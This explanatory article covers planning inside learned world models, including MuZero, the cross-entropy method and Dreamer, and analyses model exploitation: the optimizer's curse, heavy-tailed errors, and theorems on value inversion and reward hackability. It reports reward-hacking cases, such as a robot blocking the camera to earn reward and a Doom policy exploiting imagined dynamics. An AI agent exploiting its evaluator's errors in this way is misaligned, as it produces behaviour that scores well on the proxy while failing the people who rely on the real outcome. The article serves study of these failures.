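# Planning against a learned reward model inside a learned world model

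## What does it mean to plan inside a learned world model?

An agent plans inside a learned world model when it uses a trained neural network to predict the consequences of possible actions, then compares the predictions to choose what to do before acting. For example, a robot arm might have to lift a cup from a table and set it on a plate. Each of its seven joints needs a command at each of the next dozen or so moments. A program can find those commands by proposing many sequences, running each one through a network that predicts where the arm and the cup will end up, scoring the predicted outcomes, and sending the best-scoring sequence to the motors. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports something close to this on real robots. It used a network trained mostly on internet video to plan pick-and-place movements for Franka arms, a common research robot, in two laboratories, with a picture of the desired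 result as the goal.

Networks like these learn from finite data, and their predictions are wrong in some situations. Does searching for the best-scoring plan tend to find plans that score well only because a network is wrong? How often does this happen in existing systems, and which remedies work?

### Terms and notation

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from a numerical score. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, here the positions and speeds of the arm and the cup. The agent takes an *action* $a_t$, a set of joint commands. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a numerical *reward* $r_t$, which might be 1 when the cup stands on the plate and 0 otherwise. A *policy* $\pi$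 assigns a probability to every action in every state.

The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: a reward $t$ steps away gets the weight $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward when the agent follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\Big|\; \pi,\ s_0=s\Big]$$

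Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter in such a sum, and this number is called the *effective horizon*. Several of the agents below use a discount factor of 0.997, which gives about 333 steps.

These quantities all belong to the real environment, and the agent works with learned approximations of them. A *world model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A *reward model* is a network that scores states or actions. A *value function* here means a learned estimate of the return from a state. It scores the end of a plan, since a plan has to stop somewhere. An *imagined rollout* is a sequence of states generated by the world model rather than the environment. Most agents see camera images or screens, so an encoder network usually compresses these into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and the world model predicts the next latent state from the current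 one without generating images.

Together the networks give a score to any sequence of $H$ actions:

$$\hat J(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(\hat s_t,a_t)+\gamma^H\,\hat v(\hat s_H),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)$$

The hats mark network outputs. Only the starting state $\hat s_0$ is encoded from a real observation, and everything after it is predicted. The true return of the same plan depends on the environment's own transitions and rewards, and the agent learns it only by acting. MuZero, the cross-entropy method and Dreamer all try to make some version of $\hat J$ large, but in quite different ways.

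### Tree search: MuZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searched with a perfect simulator, the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with three learned functions. A representation function turns past observations (in Atari, the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them) into a latent state. A dynamics function takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. A prediction function takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which is a first guess at the moves worth trying.

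Before every move MuZero runs *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS). The root of the tree is the present latent state, each branch is a sequence of hypothetical actions, and every simulation adds one node:

1. Selection. Go down the tree from the root, and at each node take the action with the largest value of
$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$
Here $Q$ is the average predicted return found so far behind that action, $P$ is its probability under the policy output, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term favors moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried.
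2. Expansion. At the edge of the tree, compute the reward and the next latent state with the dynamics function, compute a value and a policy with the prediction function, and add the node.
3. Backup. Compute the predicted return of the branch and fold it into the average $Q$ of every action on the path.

For a branch that ends $l$ steps below the root, the predicted return at the root is

$$G=\hat r_1+\gamma\,\hat r_2+\dots+\gamma^{\,l-1}\,\hat r_l+\gamma^{\,l}\,\hat v_l$$

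where $\hat r_i$ is the predicted reward for the $i$-th action on the branch and $\hat v_l$ is the predicted value of its last state. For a node further down, the same sum starts at that node, and so does the discounting. To put invented numbers in: a three-step branch with predicted rewards 0, 0 and 1, a final value of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9 has a predicted return at the root of 0.81 + 7.29 = 8.1. Nine tenths of the score comes from the value function, which is fairly typical when rewards are rare.

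Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per search in the board games and 50 in Atari. After each search, MuZero samples a real action with probabilities based on the visit counts at the root, observes the result, and searches again from the new observation. Executing only the first part of a plan before planning again is called *replanning*, or model predictive control.

During search, MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of the tree. Below the root it relies entirely on its learned networks, so the search can in principle try illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. The search still works because the networks have learned to give illegal moves little probability and to keep the value of a finished game constant.

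MuZero trains on recorded play. The training procedure unrolls the dynamics function for five steps along the actions MuZero took, and compares the predicted rewards, policies and values with the rewards the environment gave, the move probabilities from the search, and a value target. The value target is the final result in board games, and several steps of real reward plus a later search value in Atari. The loss contains no term that makes a latent state resemble the board or the screen. A latent state only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy, and researchers call such a model *value-equivalent*.

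### Trajectory optimization: the cross-entropy method

Tree search suits problems with a short list of moves at each step. Joint commands are continuous numbers, so for the arm it is more natural to adjust the whole action sequence at once, which is *trajectory optimization*. One widely used version is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). A plan of 12 steps for seven joints is a list of 84 numbers, and CEM keeps a bell curve for each of them, with a mean and a spread. The sample sizes here are only illustrative:

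1. Draw 1,000 complete plans from the bell curves.
2. Run each plan through the world model and compute its score $\hat J$.
3. Keep the best 100 plans and discard the rest.
4. Set the mean and spread of each bell curve to the mean and spread of those 100.
5. Repeat, perhaps ten times. The spread shrinks and the plans bunch together in a region with a high predicted score.

The arm then executes the first command of the average plan, observes the table again and starts over. With these settings, it compares 10,000 imagined rollouts to choose one command.

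CEM needs only scores, so it works with any world model that runs forward. A planner can instead differentiate the score with respect to the actions and use the gradient to change the plan in the direction that raises the score. According to *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), earlier work commonly avoided derivatives in order to be robust to errors in the model.

### Training a policy in imagination: Dreamer

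Dreamer does its optimizing before it acts. It trains a policy on imagined rollouts, then samples from that policy when it acts. The third version is the easiest to follow, as presented in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

Training starts from a state in the agent's stored experience. A policy network, the actor, samples an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the two alternate up to a horizon of 16 steps. The reward model labels each step, and a value function, the critic, estimates what would follow. From these predictions the algorithm computes a target for every imagined state:

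$$R_t^{\lambda}=r_t+c_t\,\gamma\,\big[\lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}+(1-\lambda)\,v_t\big]$$

At the last imagined step, the target is the critic's estimate. The flag $c_t$ is 1 as long as the model predicts that the episode continues. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how soon the critic's estimate takes over from predicted rewards. In effect, the target averages over plans of different lengths, each scored much as MuZero scores a branch. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions with high targets, and the critic learns to predict the targets. The agent then returns to the environment to collect more experience for the world model.

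The critic matters more here than one might expect when the model imagines 16 steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.997 and a constant reward, those steps make up about 5 percent of the return, and the critic has to estimate the rest.

The Dreamer papers have moved from one way of updating the actor to another. The first sends a gradient through the world model. Because every piece is a neural network, the algorithm can compute how a small change in an action would change the next latent state, and how that would change the predicted return, then adjust the actor accordingly. The second, Reinforce, is a *policy gradient* method, also used to fine-tune language models. It samples actions, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to $R_t^{\lambda}-v_t$, the amount by which the target exceeded the critic's estimate. The world model produces the samples and their scores,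 but the update never uses its derivatives. This difference matters when the model has errors, because the first method follows the learned model's slopes even where the real world has no such slope, whereas Reinforce can only strengthen actions that the actor already tries.

The original Dreamer of 2019 used only gradients through the world model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the DreamerV2 paper, combined these gradients with Reinforce in one loss. Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari, and gradients through the world model worked substantially better on continuous control, so DreamerV2 used each alone in its own domain. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the first preprint of DreamerV3, kept that division, but the *Nature* version uses Reinforce for both discrete and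 continuous actions.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4, a larger system with two billion parameters, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They keep the transformer that contains the world model frozen while the policy learns. The policy update depends on whether a sampled action did better or worse than the critic's estimate, but not on the size of the difference, and includes a penalty for moving away from a policy that imitates the recorded players. In the loss as written, no gradient passes through the dynamics.

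| Agent | Continuous actions | Discrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Gradient through the world model | Gradient through the world model (approximate) |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Gradient through the world model | Sampled scores |
| DreamerV3, first preprint (2023) | Gradient through the world model | Sampled scores |
| DreamerV3, *Nature* (2025) | Sampled scores | Sampled scores |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | None in Minecraft (mouse movement split into 121 classes) | Sampled scores |

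Dreamer is often described as an agent that differentiates through its own world model, which is true of the 2019 paper, only partly true of the next two, and no longer true of the 2025 versions.

### Searching at decision time or training beforehand

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) uses the term *decision-time planning* for using the model to select an action and *background planning* for using it to update a policy. CEM with replanning does only decision-time planning, and Dreamer does only background planning. MuZero does both, since its search picks the move and supplies the training target for the policy network.

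A decision-time planner uses more computation than a trained policy because it searches at every step, but it can respond at once to situations that are new to its policy, where the policy alone can be brittle. Hamrick and colleagues tried to measure where search helps MuZero. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100 percent, a variant with only one step of lookahead reached a median of 46.7 percent across their environments. Using deeper search only to compute policy updates raised this to 68.5 percent, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7 percent. They conclude that planning helps most during learning. He and colleagues, working with Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, found that search did substantially better than the policy network alone at every stage of training, though they caution that some of the advantage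 may come from the value function and not from the world model. How much decision-time search adds probably depends on how close the policy network already is to the best possible play.

The first Dreamer paper compares Dreamer with PlaNet, an earlier agent that has the same type of world model but searches online at every step. After five million environment steps on 20 visual control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points and PlaNet 332. Dreamer also has a value function that estimates rewards beyond the end of the rollout, which PlaNet lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search versus training.

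Errors affect the two approaches differently because selection happens in different places. A decision-time planner compares many candidates for its current situation, acts on a top-scoring one, and gets a fresh observation before choosing again. Training in imagination spreads selection over many small updates and stores the result in the policy's weights. If the policy has learned a habit that earns reward only in imagination, a new observation alone does not remove it, and the policy needs further training on better predictions.

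### Where such agents are in use

The Dreamer 4 agent learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play and practice in imagination, without interacting with the game during training. It then obtained diamonds in 0.7 percent of 1,000 test episodes of one hour each. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to do this. When a person played inside the world model, the model simulated 14 of 16 set tasks correctly, compared with 5 of 16 for the best earlier model. Items in the imagined inventory still sometimes changed over time.

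In robotics, V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and its action-conditioned version needed fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses that the robot arms worked without task-specific training or any reward. *LeWorldModel* (2026) learns end to end from images and belongs to the same family of architectures, which predict in latent space rather than in pixels. In a parallel development, robot policies are trained inside video models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a video-generating model learned from images of real robot interactions replaces the simulator, while a second, lighter world model supplies the gradients for the policy. The method was tested on manipulation, and on manipulation combined with walking. For indoor navigation, *DreamerNav* names DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2,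 an agent built around model predictive control, as the two leading approaches. Most of the systems described here are research systems.

### What the reward model learns from

In the published versions of MuZero and Dreamer, the reward model learns to predict a score that already exists. MuZero learns from the reward the environment returned, such as points in an Atari game or the result of a game of Go. The first three versions of Dreamer also predict rewards recorded from the environment. Dreamer 4 trains without a live environment, but its reward labels come from events logged in the game, such as obtaining a particular item. In each case, a researcher can run the policy in the real game, where errors in the reward model show up as a gap between the predicted and actual scores.

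An agent that plans toward what people want would need a reward model trained on human judgments, such as which of two outcomes a person preferred. The search and training procedures above would run unchanged, but the published MuZero and Dreamer results do not test this extension. The reward model's predictions could also be checked only against more human judgments, because there would be no game score to compare them with.

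## Why would a planner find the errors in its own models?

A plan can get a high predicted score because it would work, or because one of the networks is wrong about it. The planner ranks plans by score alone, so the search doesn't distinguish between the two cases. *Model exploitation* means choosing behavior that scores well only because a learned model is wrong, and that does worse in reality. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, the phrase became standard after two papers from 2018 and 2019, though a 1996 control paper already used "exploit" in roughly this sense.

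### The argument in steps

People who worry about this often picture an agent built much like MuZero, with an action network (the policy) proposing moves to the tree search. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The evaluator gives roughly correct scores to outcomes that resemble its training data.
2. It gives some other outcomes a far higher score than they deserve.
3. The planner generates many plans, predicts their outcomes, and returns the plan with the highest score.
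4. The planner can generate at least one plan whose predicted outcome is among the overrated ones.
5. That plan scores higher than every sound plan the planner considers.
6. So the planner returns the overrated plan, and the agent executes it.

The action network, the world model and the tree search together amount to a search for inputs that inflate the value function's output, because the search favors high scores, including those that are high by mistake. This doesn't require any part of the agent to be malicious.

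The same argument applies when the error is in the world model rather than the evaluator. Suppose the world model predicts that the robot arm can swing the cup onto the plate at full speed, but the cup would actually slip. The evaluator then gives a correct score to an outcome that won't occur.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts an example of an error in the reward model. A robot that should have grasped an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly rewarded this. The robot learned by trial and error, without a learned world model, but a planner with the same reward model could find the same trick without ever having tried it.

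Few people would dispute that a network trained on finite data overrates some inputs. Returning the highest-scoring plan is a design choice, and people disagree about whether a capable agent has to work that way. The argument relies mostly on the claims that the planner can reach an overrated outcome and that this outcome scores higher than the outcome of any sound plan. Both claims depend on the size, frequency and location of the errors.

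### Splitting the error into parts

For a deterministic environment, the gap between the predicted score of a plan and its actual return splits exactly into three parts. Let $s_t$ be the states the plan would really produce, $r$ the true reward, and $v$ the true return that the agent would go on to collect once the plan ends. Then

$$\hat J-J=\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\hat r(\hat s_t,a_t)-r(\hat s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[r(\hat s_t,a_t)-r(s_t,a_t)\big]+\gamma^H\big[v(\hat s_H)-v(s_H)\big]}_{\text{dynamics error}}+\underbrace{\gamma^H\big[\hat v(\hat s_H)-v(\hat s_H)\big]}_{\text{value error}}$$

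The reward error is the reward model's mistake about the imagined states, taking those states as given. The dynamics error is the difference between what the imagined states are truly worth and what the real states are worth. The value error is the value function's mistake about the last imagined state.

The numbers in this cup example are invented and ignore discounting. The plan's predicted score is 8, with a reward of 1 for a cup on the plate and a final value of 7. The cup actually slips and lands on the table, which earns no reward and leaves a true value of 3. A perfect judge shown the *imagined* ending would have given it a reward of 1 and a value of 6. The reward error is 0, and the value error is 7 - 6 = 1. The dynamics error is 1 + 3 = 4, because the imagined ending deserves 1 more in reward and 3 more in value than the real one. The three errors add up to 5, the difference between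 the predicted 8 and the actual 3.

Splitting the error between the world model and the reward model assumes that an imagined state corresponds to some possible real state, and so has a true reward. This is doubtful for value-equivalent models such as MuZero's, and where it fails, only the total error is well defined. An imagined state can also be physically impossible, such as a cup halfway through a table. Attributing the error to the world model, which produced the state, or to the reward model, which scored it highly, is then a matter of convention.

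Reward errors add up over the plan, so a reward model that is off by at most 0.01 at each step contributes at most 0.01 times the effective horizon to the error in the plan's score. The value error is multiplied by $\gamma^H$, which shrinks as the plan gets longer but is still about 0.95 with Dreamer's settings, so almost all of that error reaches the score.

Dynamics errors can compound, since each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. A standard result, the simulation lemma, bounds the damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a sharp version that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. Write $h$ for the effective horizon, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model is perfect, then for every policy

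$$|\hat J-J|\;\le\; h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

A simple case reaches this bound. Suppose the arm earns 1 point for every step on which it still holds the cup, each step carries a 1 percent chance of dropping it permanently, and the world model predicts no drops at all. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, the predicted return is 10 and the true return is about 9.2. With 100 steps they are 100 and about 50, and with 333 steps they are 333 and about 77. The same 1 percent error therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the predicted return at the shortest horizon and about 77 percent at the longest. This is the worst case, and the gap is much smaller if the world model's errors partly cancel or the agent can recover from them.

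### The optimizer's curse

All of this concerns the error of a given plan, but a planner chooses the plan with the highest score. Choosing this way favors plans whose scores are too high as well as plans that are good. This is the *optimizer's curse*, and it occurs even when the errors average to zero over all plans.

In the extreme case, every plan is equally good and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner then picks the plan with the largest positive error. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true value by 1.5 among 10 plans, 3.2 among 1,000, and 3.9 among 10,000. This excess grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for $n$ plans. Because all the plans are equally good, the agent loses only computing time and an accurate estimate of its plan's value.

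In a more realistic case, the plans differ in quality. Let true values also be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and independent of the errors. A score is now the sum of two equally variable parts, so on average half of its distance above the mean comes from the plan's true value. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. For 10 plans, the figures are 2.2 and 1.1. The prediction is badly inflated in both cases, but the agent that compared 1,000 plans still does about twice as well as the one that compared 10.

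In general the real share of the apparent gain is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_V$ is the spread of true values and $\sigma_E$ the spread of errors. If errors vary three times as much as true values, only a tenth of the gain is real, and the winner among 1,000 plans has a true value of about 1.0. That's a poor return on the search, but it is still better than the average plan, and it still improves with more search. So the optimizer's curse on its own explains why a planner's predictions are too optimistic, but it does not explain why planning would make things worse.

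If the designer knows the spread of true values and the spread of errors, the standard correction is to multiply each score's distance from the mean by the fraction of the score variance that comes from true values. When all plans are equally uncertain, this removes the overestimate without changing the ranking. When uncertainty differs, it can change which plan is chosen. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A familiar kind of plan scores 3 with an error spread of 0.5, and a strange one scores 4 with an error spread of 2. The corrected scores are 2.4 and 0.8, so the familiar plan wins. However, the correction needs good estimates of the spreads, and a search over a very large space of plans may well find one whose uncertainty has been estimated wrongly.

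### When more search does harm

The reassuring result depends on errors being normally distributed with the same spread everywhere. Search can become harmful if a few errors are enormous, or if errors grow in the direction the search moves.

Rare, very large errors are easy to add to the example. Keep the normal values and errors, but let one plan in 1,000 contain a glitch that raises its score by 20 points. In one version the glitch has no effect on how well the plan really works. In another it also makes the plan 5 points worse in reality. The average true value of the winning plan is then:

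| Plans compared | No glitch | Glitch without real harm | Glitch with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | −3.9 |

A search over 10 plans almost never includes a glitched plan, but 63 percent of searches over 1,000 plans include at least one. A glitched plan then wins, because 20 points is far more than any ordinary plan can make up. If the glitched plans do no real harm, the planner loses most of the benefit of searching and does about as well as it did with 10 plans. If they do real harm, the planner does a little better with 100 plans than with 10, but with 1,000 it does considerably worse than a plan picked at random.

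Over randomly chosen plans, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 without the glitch and still 0.57 with the harmful one. A designer who tested the evaluator on a few hundred random plans might see nothing wrong with it.

The glitch is a crude version of what statisticians call a heavy tail. When errors have light tails, an extremely high score usually comes from a fairly good plan with a fairly lucky error, but when errors have much heavier tails than true values, it usually comes from an ordinary plan with a huge error. If these heavy-tailed errors are also independent of the true values, the winning plan's true value falls back toward the average as the search grows. It ends up below the average only if large errors also tend to occur with bad outcomes, as in the last column. That is an additional assumption, though it seems plausible in many physical tasks, since an action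 extreme enough to cause a large model error may also be extreme enough to break something.

When a model's errors grow in the direction of search, a planner finds them without any luck. Let $x$ be how much faster the arm moves than it did in the training data. Suppose the true return is $2x-x^2$, because speed saves time at first and then makes the cup slip, while a model fitted to data near $x=0$ has learned only the benefit of speed and predicts $2x$. At $x=0.1$ the model's error is only 0.01. A planner that may go up to $x=1$ picks $x=1$ and gets a true return of 1, the best available. If the limit is $x=3$, it picks $x=3$, where the predicted return is 6 and the true return is −3. Neural networks generally predict worse far from their training data, and searching for a higher score leads a planner away from that data whenever the predicted score keeps rising, so this seems the more worrying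 of the two mechanisms for learned world models.

A planner's algorithm and the number of plans it compares both affect how strongly it selects for such errors. The cross-entropy method draws later samples near the best earlier plans, so a broad region of overrated plans will attract the whole search. The search may not settle on a very narrow error, because one overrated plan among the 100 kept in a round shifts their average only slightly. MuZero's Atari searches are small and rely on the policy network, which probably limits the errors any single search can find, although training repeats the search many times.

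Skalse and colleagues sketch the same rise and fall for imperfect reward functions in general. The true reward first rises with the imperfect one, then collapses while the imperfect one keeps rising. They point to plots of this shape in earlier experiments, one with learned reward models and one with hand-written rewards. Pan and colleagues (2022), who ran the second, found reward hacking in five of nine settings, so the pattern occurs in practice but not always.

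### The value-inversion theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines whether a learned world model can be imperfect and still never rank two policies in the wrong order, without assuming any distribution of errors.

Let $\mathcal T$ be the real transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and let $\mathcal T'$ be the learned one. Write $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $\mathcal T$ governs what happens. The two models are *exploitable*, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

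$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)>J_{\mathcal T}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi')>J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

In the cup example, carrying the cup slowly might really be better than carrying it fast, while the learned model ranks carrying it fast higher. The paper calls this kind of reversal a *value inversion*.

Two models have no inversions if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically. According to the theorem, every other pair of transition models is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. A set contains an open subset if it includes a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, along with all policies that have nearly the same action probabilities.

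That covers the set of all policies, the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best return, however small, and the set of policies that pick one favored action in each state with at least, say, 99 percent probability. Restricting the set to good or nearly deterministic policies therefore does not get rid of inversions.

The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At every point, each model has a gradient, the direction in which the return under that model rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions anywhere in the open subset, there is some direction in which one return rises and the other falls. A small step forward and a small step back along it give two policies that the models rank in opposite order. If the gradients point the same way everywhere in the subset, the models are equivalent. Most of the proof is about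 this second case. It uses the fact that the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to all policies.

The 2026 definition copies one that Skalse and colleagues gave for rewards. They keep the environment fixed and compare a true reward function with an imperfect substitute, a *proxy*. The pair is *hackable* if some policy beats another under the proxy but loses to it under the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the true ranking of any two sets of rooms. Rewarding only the attic makes the pair hackable, because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth 2 points together.

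Skalse and colleagues then proved that on any policy set with an open subset, a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward is always hackable. In the cleaning example, the two-room proxy was safe when the robot made definite choices of rooms, but it can rank policies in the wrong order once the robot can randomize. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another cleans both the attic and the kitchen 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The first robot has the higher proxy score, 1 versus 0.9, but the second has the higher true score, 1.8 versus 1.

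Their proof does not carry over to world models, because the return is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. The 2026 paper proves a more general statement about any two value functions of this type, which includes the earlier theorem as a special case. It also shows that every exploitable pair of world models yields a hackable pair of rewards, but a hackable pair of rewards does not always yield an exploitable pair of world models. For example, suppose one reward function gives reward for pressing the left button and another for pressing the right one, regardless of the state. These two reward functions are hackable, but no mistake about the dynamics can affect which button is better.

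The two cases differ again on finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for such sets, and the 2026 paper adds a minor condition that their proof needed. World models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample is a small task with three policies. The guarantee fails there only because every possible world model ranks the policies correctly, so no model with a different ranking exists, exploitable or not. Whether some simple condition rules out exploitation on finite sets remains open.

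### What the theorem leaves open

An inversion can be tiny. Suppose that at some policy the true gradient is (1, 0) and the learned model's gradient is (1, 0.01). The theorem applies, and an inverting direction is about (0.005, −1). Moving one unit in that direction raises the true return by 0.005 and lowers the predicted return by 0.005. Moving one unit along the model's own gradient raises the true return by almost 1. A planner that follows the model's gradient would therefore improve the true return, even though the model meets the definition of exploitable.

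A small step uphill on the learned score does harm only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, which is a much stronger condition than being different. In the fast-arm example, this happens once $x$ passes 1.

The paper's own examples support this. They use a three-state environment where the highest possible return is 10, and policies with a single adjustable number. One learned model puts up to 81 percent of its probability on wrong next states, and its largest inversion is 0.66 points. Another is more accurate by that measure, misplacing up to 64 percent, but has a larger inversion of 4.35 points. In both cases, a worst-case bound would have allowed more than 8 points. The paper acknowledges that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety, and adds a graded version of its definition and a planning horizon within which inversions above a chosen size are impossible.

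Even when an inversion exists, it may not be near the planner's path. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies that are excellent in reality but score badly under the proxy. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and an inversion of that kind hardly matters. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is therefore a bit surprising. The theorem supports the weaker claim that a proof of safety cannot rest on the absence of inversions, at least when the agent can choose among all policies. It also covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply to the robot arm.

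Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a definition closer to what a designer would worry about in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts from a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that baseline. The proxy is hackable if the policy that is best according to the proxy, $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$, does worse in truth than the baseline:

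$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}})<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which builds on this definition, describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The definition depends only on where optimization ends up, so harmless inversions along the way don't count. By an analogous test, the harmful glitch in the table is a failure because the chosen plan is worse than the average plan, while the glitch without real harm is not. The test assumes that the optimizer finds the proxy's best policy, which practical planners often fail to do.

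### Comparison with adversarial images

People often explain overrated plans by analogy with adversarial images. An attacker takes a photograph that a network classifies correctly and adjusts the pixels, usually by following the network's gradient, until the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The change can be too small for a person to notice. A planner that uses gradients adjusts its plan in a mathematically similar way, while the networks stay fixed.

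A planner's ordinary operation can expose errors in its models without an outside attacker like the one in the image case, so keeping strangers away from the inputs doesn't help. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies this concern to alignment proposals in which a helper network assists in training a main system. It rates how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have, and finds some risk in every proposal and a high risk in many, though it calls the ratings subjective. In an agent that plans against a learned evaluator, the incentive comes from the search, which selects an overrated plan whenever that plan has the top score.

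Unlike an attacker, however, a planner does not search for errors as such. An attacker discards every input the network gets right and needs only one error, even a small one, that changes the label. A planner returns the plan with the highest score, even if that plan is sound, so the argument depends heavily on how high the overrated plans score compared with the best sound plans.

A planner also has less control over the input. An attacker can set each pixel separately, which for a common image size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors means about 150,000 numbers. The arm's 12-step plan has 84 numbers, and they affect the evaluator only through the predicted dynamics. For a reward that depends on the predicted state, the gradient is a product,

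$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial \hat s}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat s}{\partial a}$$

and a change of state that would fool the reward model is out of reach if no sequence of actions produces it in the world model. An accurate world model therefore works as a filter. The effect is probably similar to picking the highest-scoring picture from the output of a face generator: even with a flawed face detector as the judge, the winner is likely to be a face, because the generator produces little else.

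But the world model that acts as this filter is also a learned network. Actions unlike those in its training data can drive it into latent states that no real observation would produce, and the evaluator wasn't trained on those states either. A planner can therefore combine a mistake in the dynamics with a mistake in the evaluator, whereas an attacker on an image classifier has only one network to exploit. The protection the dynamics give depends on how accurate the world model is for the actions the search proposes, and its accuracy on recorded data is only weak evidence of that.

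## How often do planners exploit learned dynamics in experiments?

Finding out whether a plan exploits its model requires executing the plan and comparing the result with the prediction. Researchers mostly do this in simulators, where trials are easy to run and every plan can start from exactly the same state.

### A policy trained inside a learned Doom game

The best-known early example comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

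Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network on these recordings to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The second network outputs a mixture of five bell curves, and sampling from it produces the next frame of the imagined game. They then trained a small policy of 1,088 parameters entirely in the imagined game, much as Dreamer does, but with an evolutionary algorithm that favors higher-scoring variants. They ran the policy in the real game only after this training.

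In early runs, the policy found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball did start to form, certain movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the policy's inputs included the second network's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

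They then varied the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into drawing each imagined frame, and trained a policy at each setting:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

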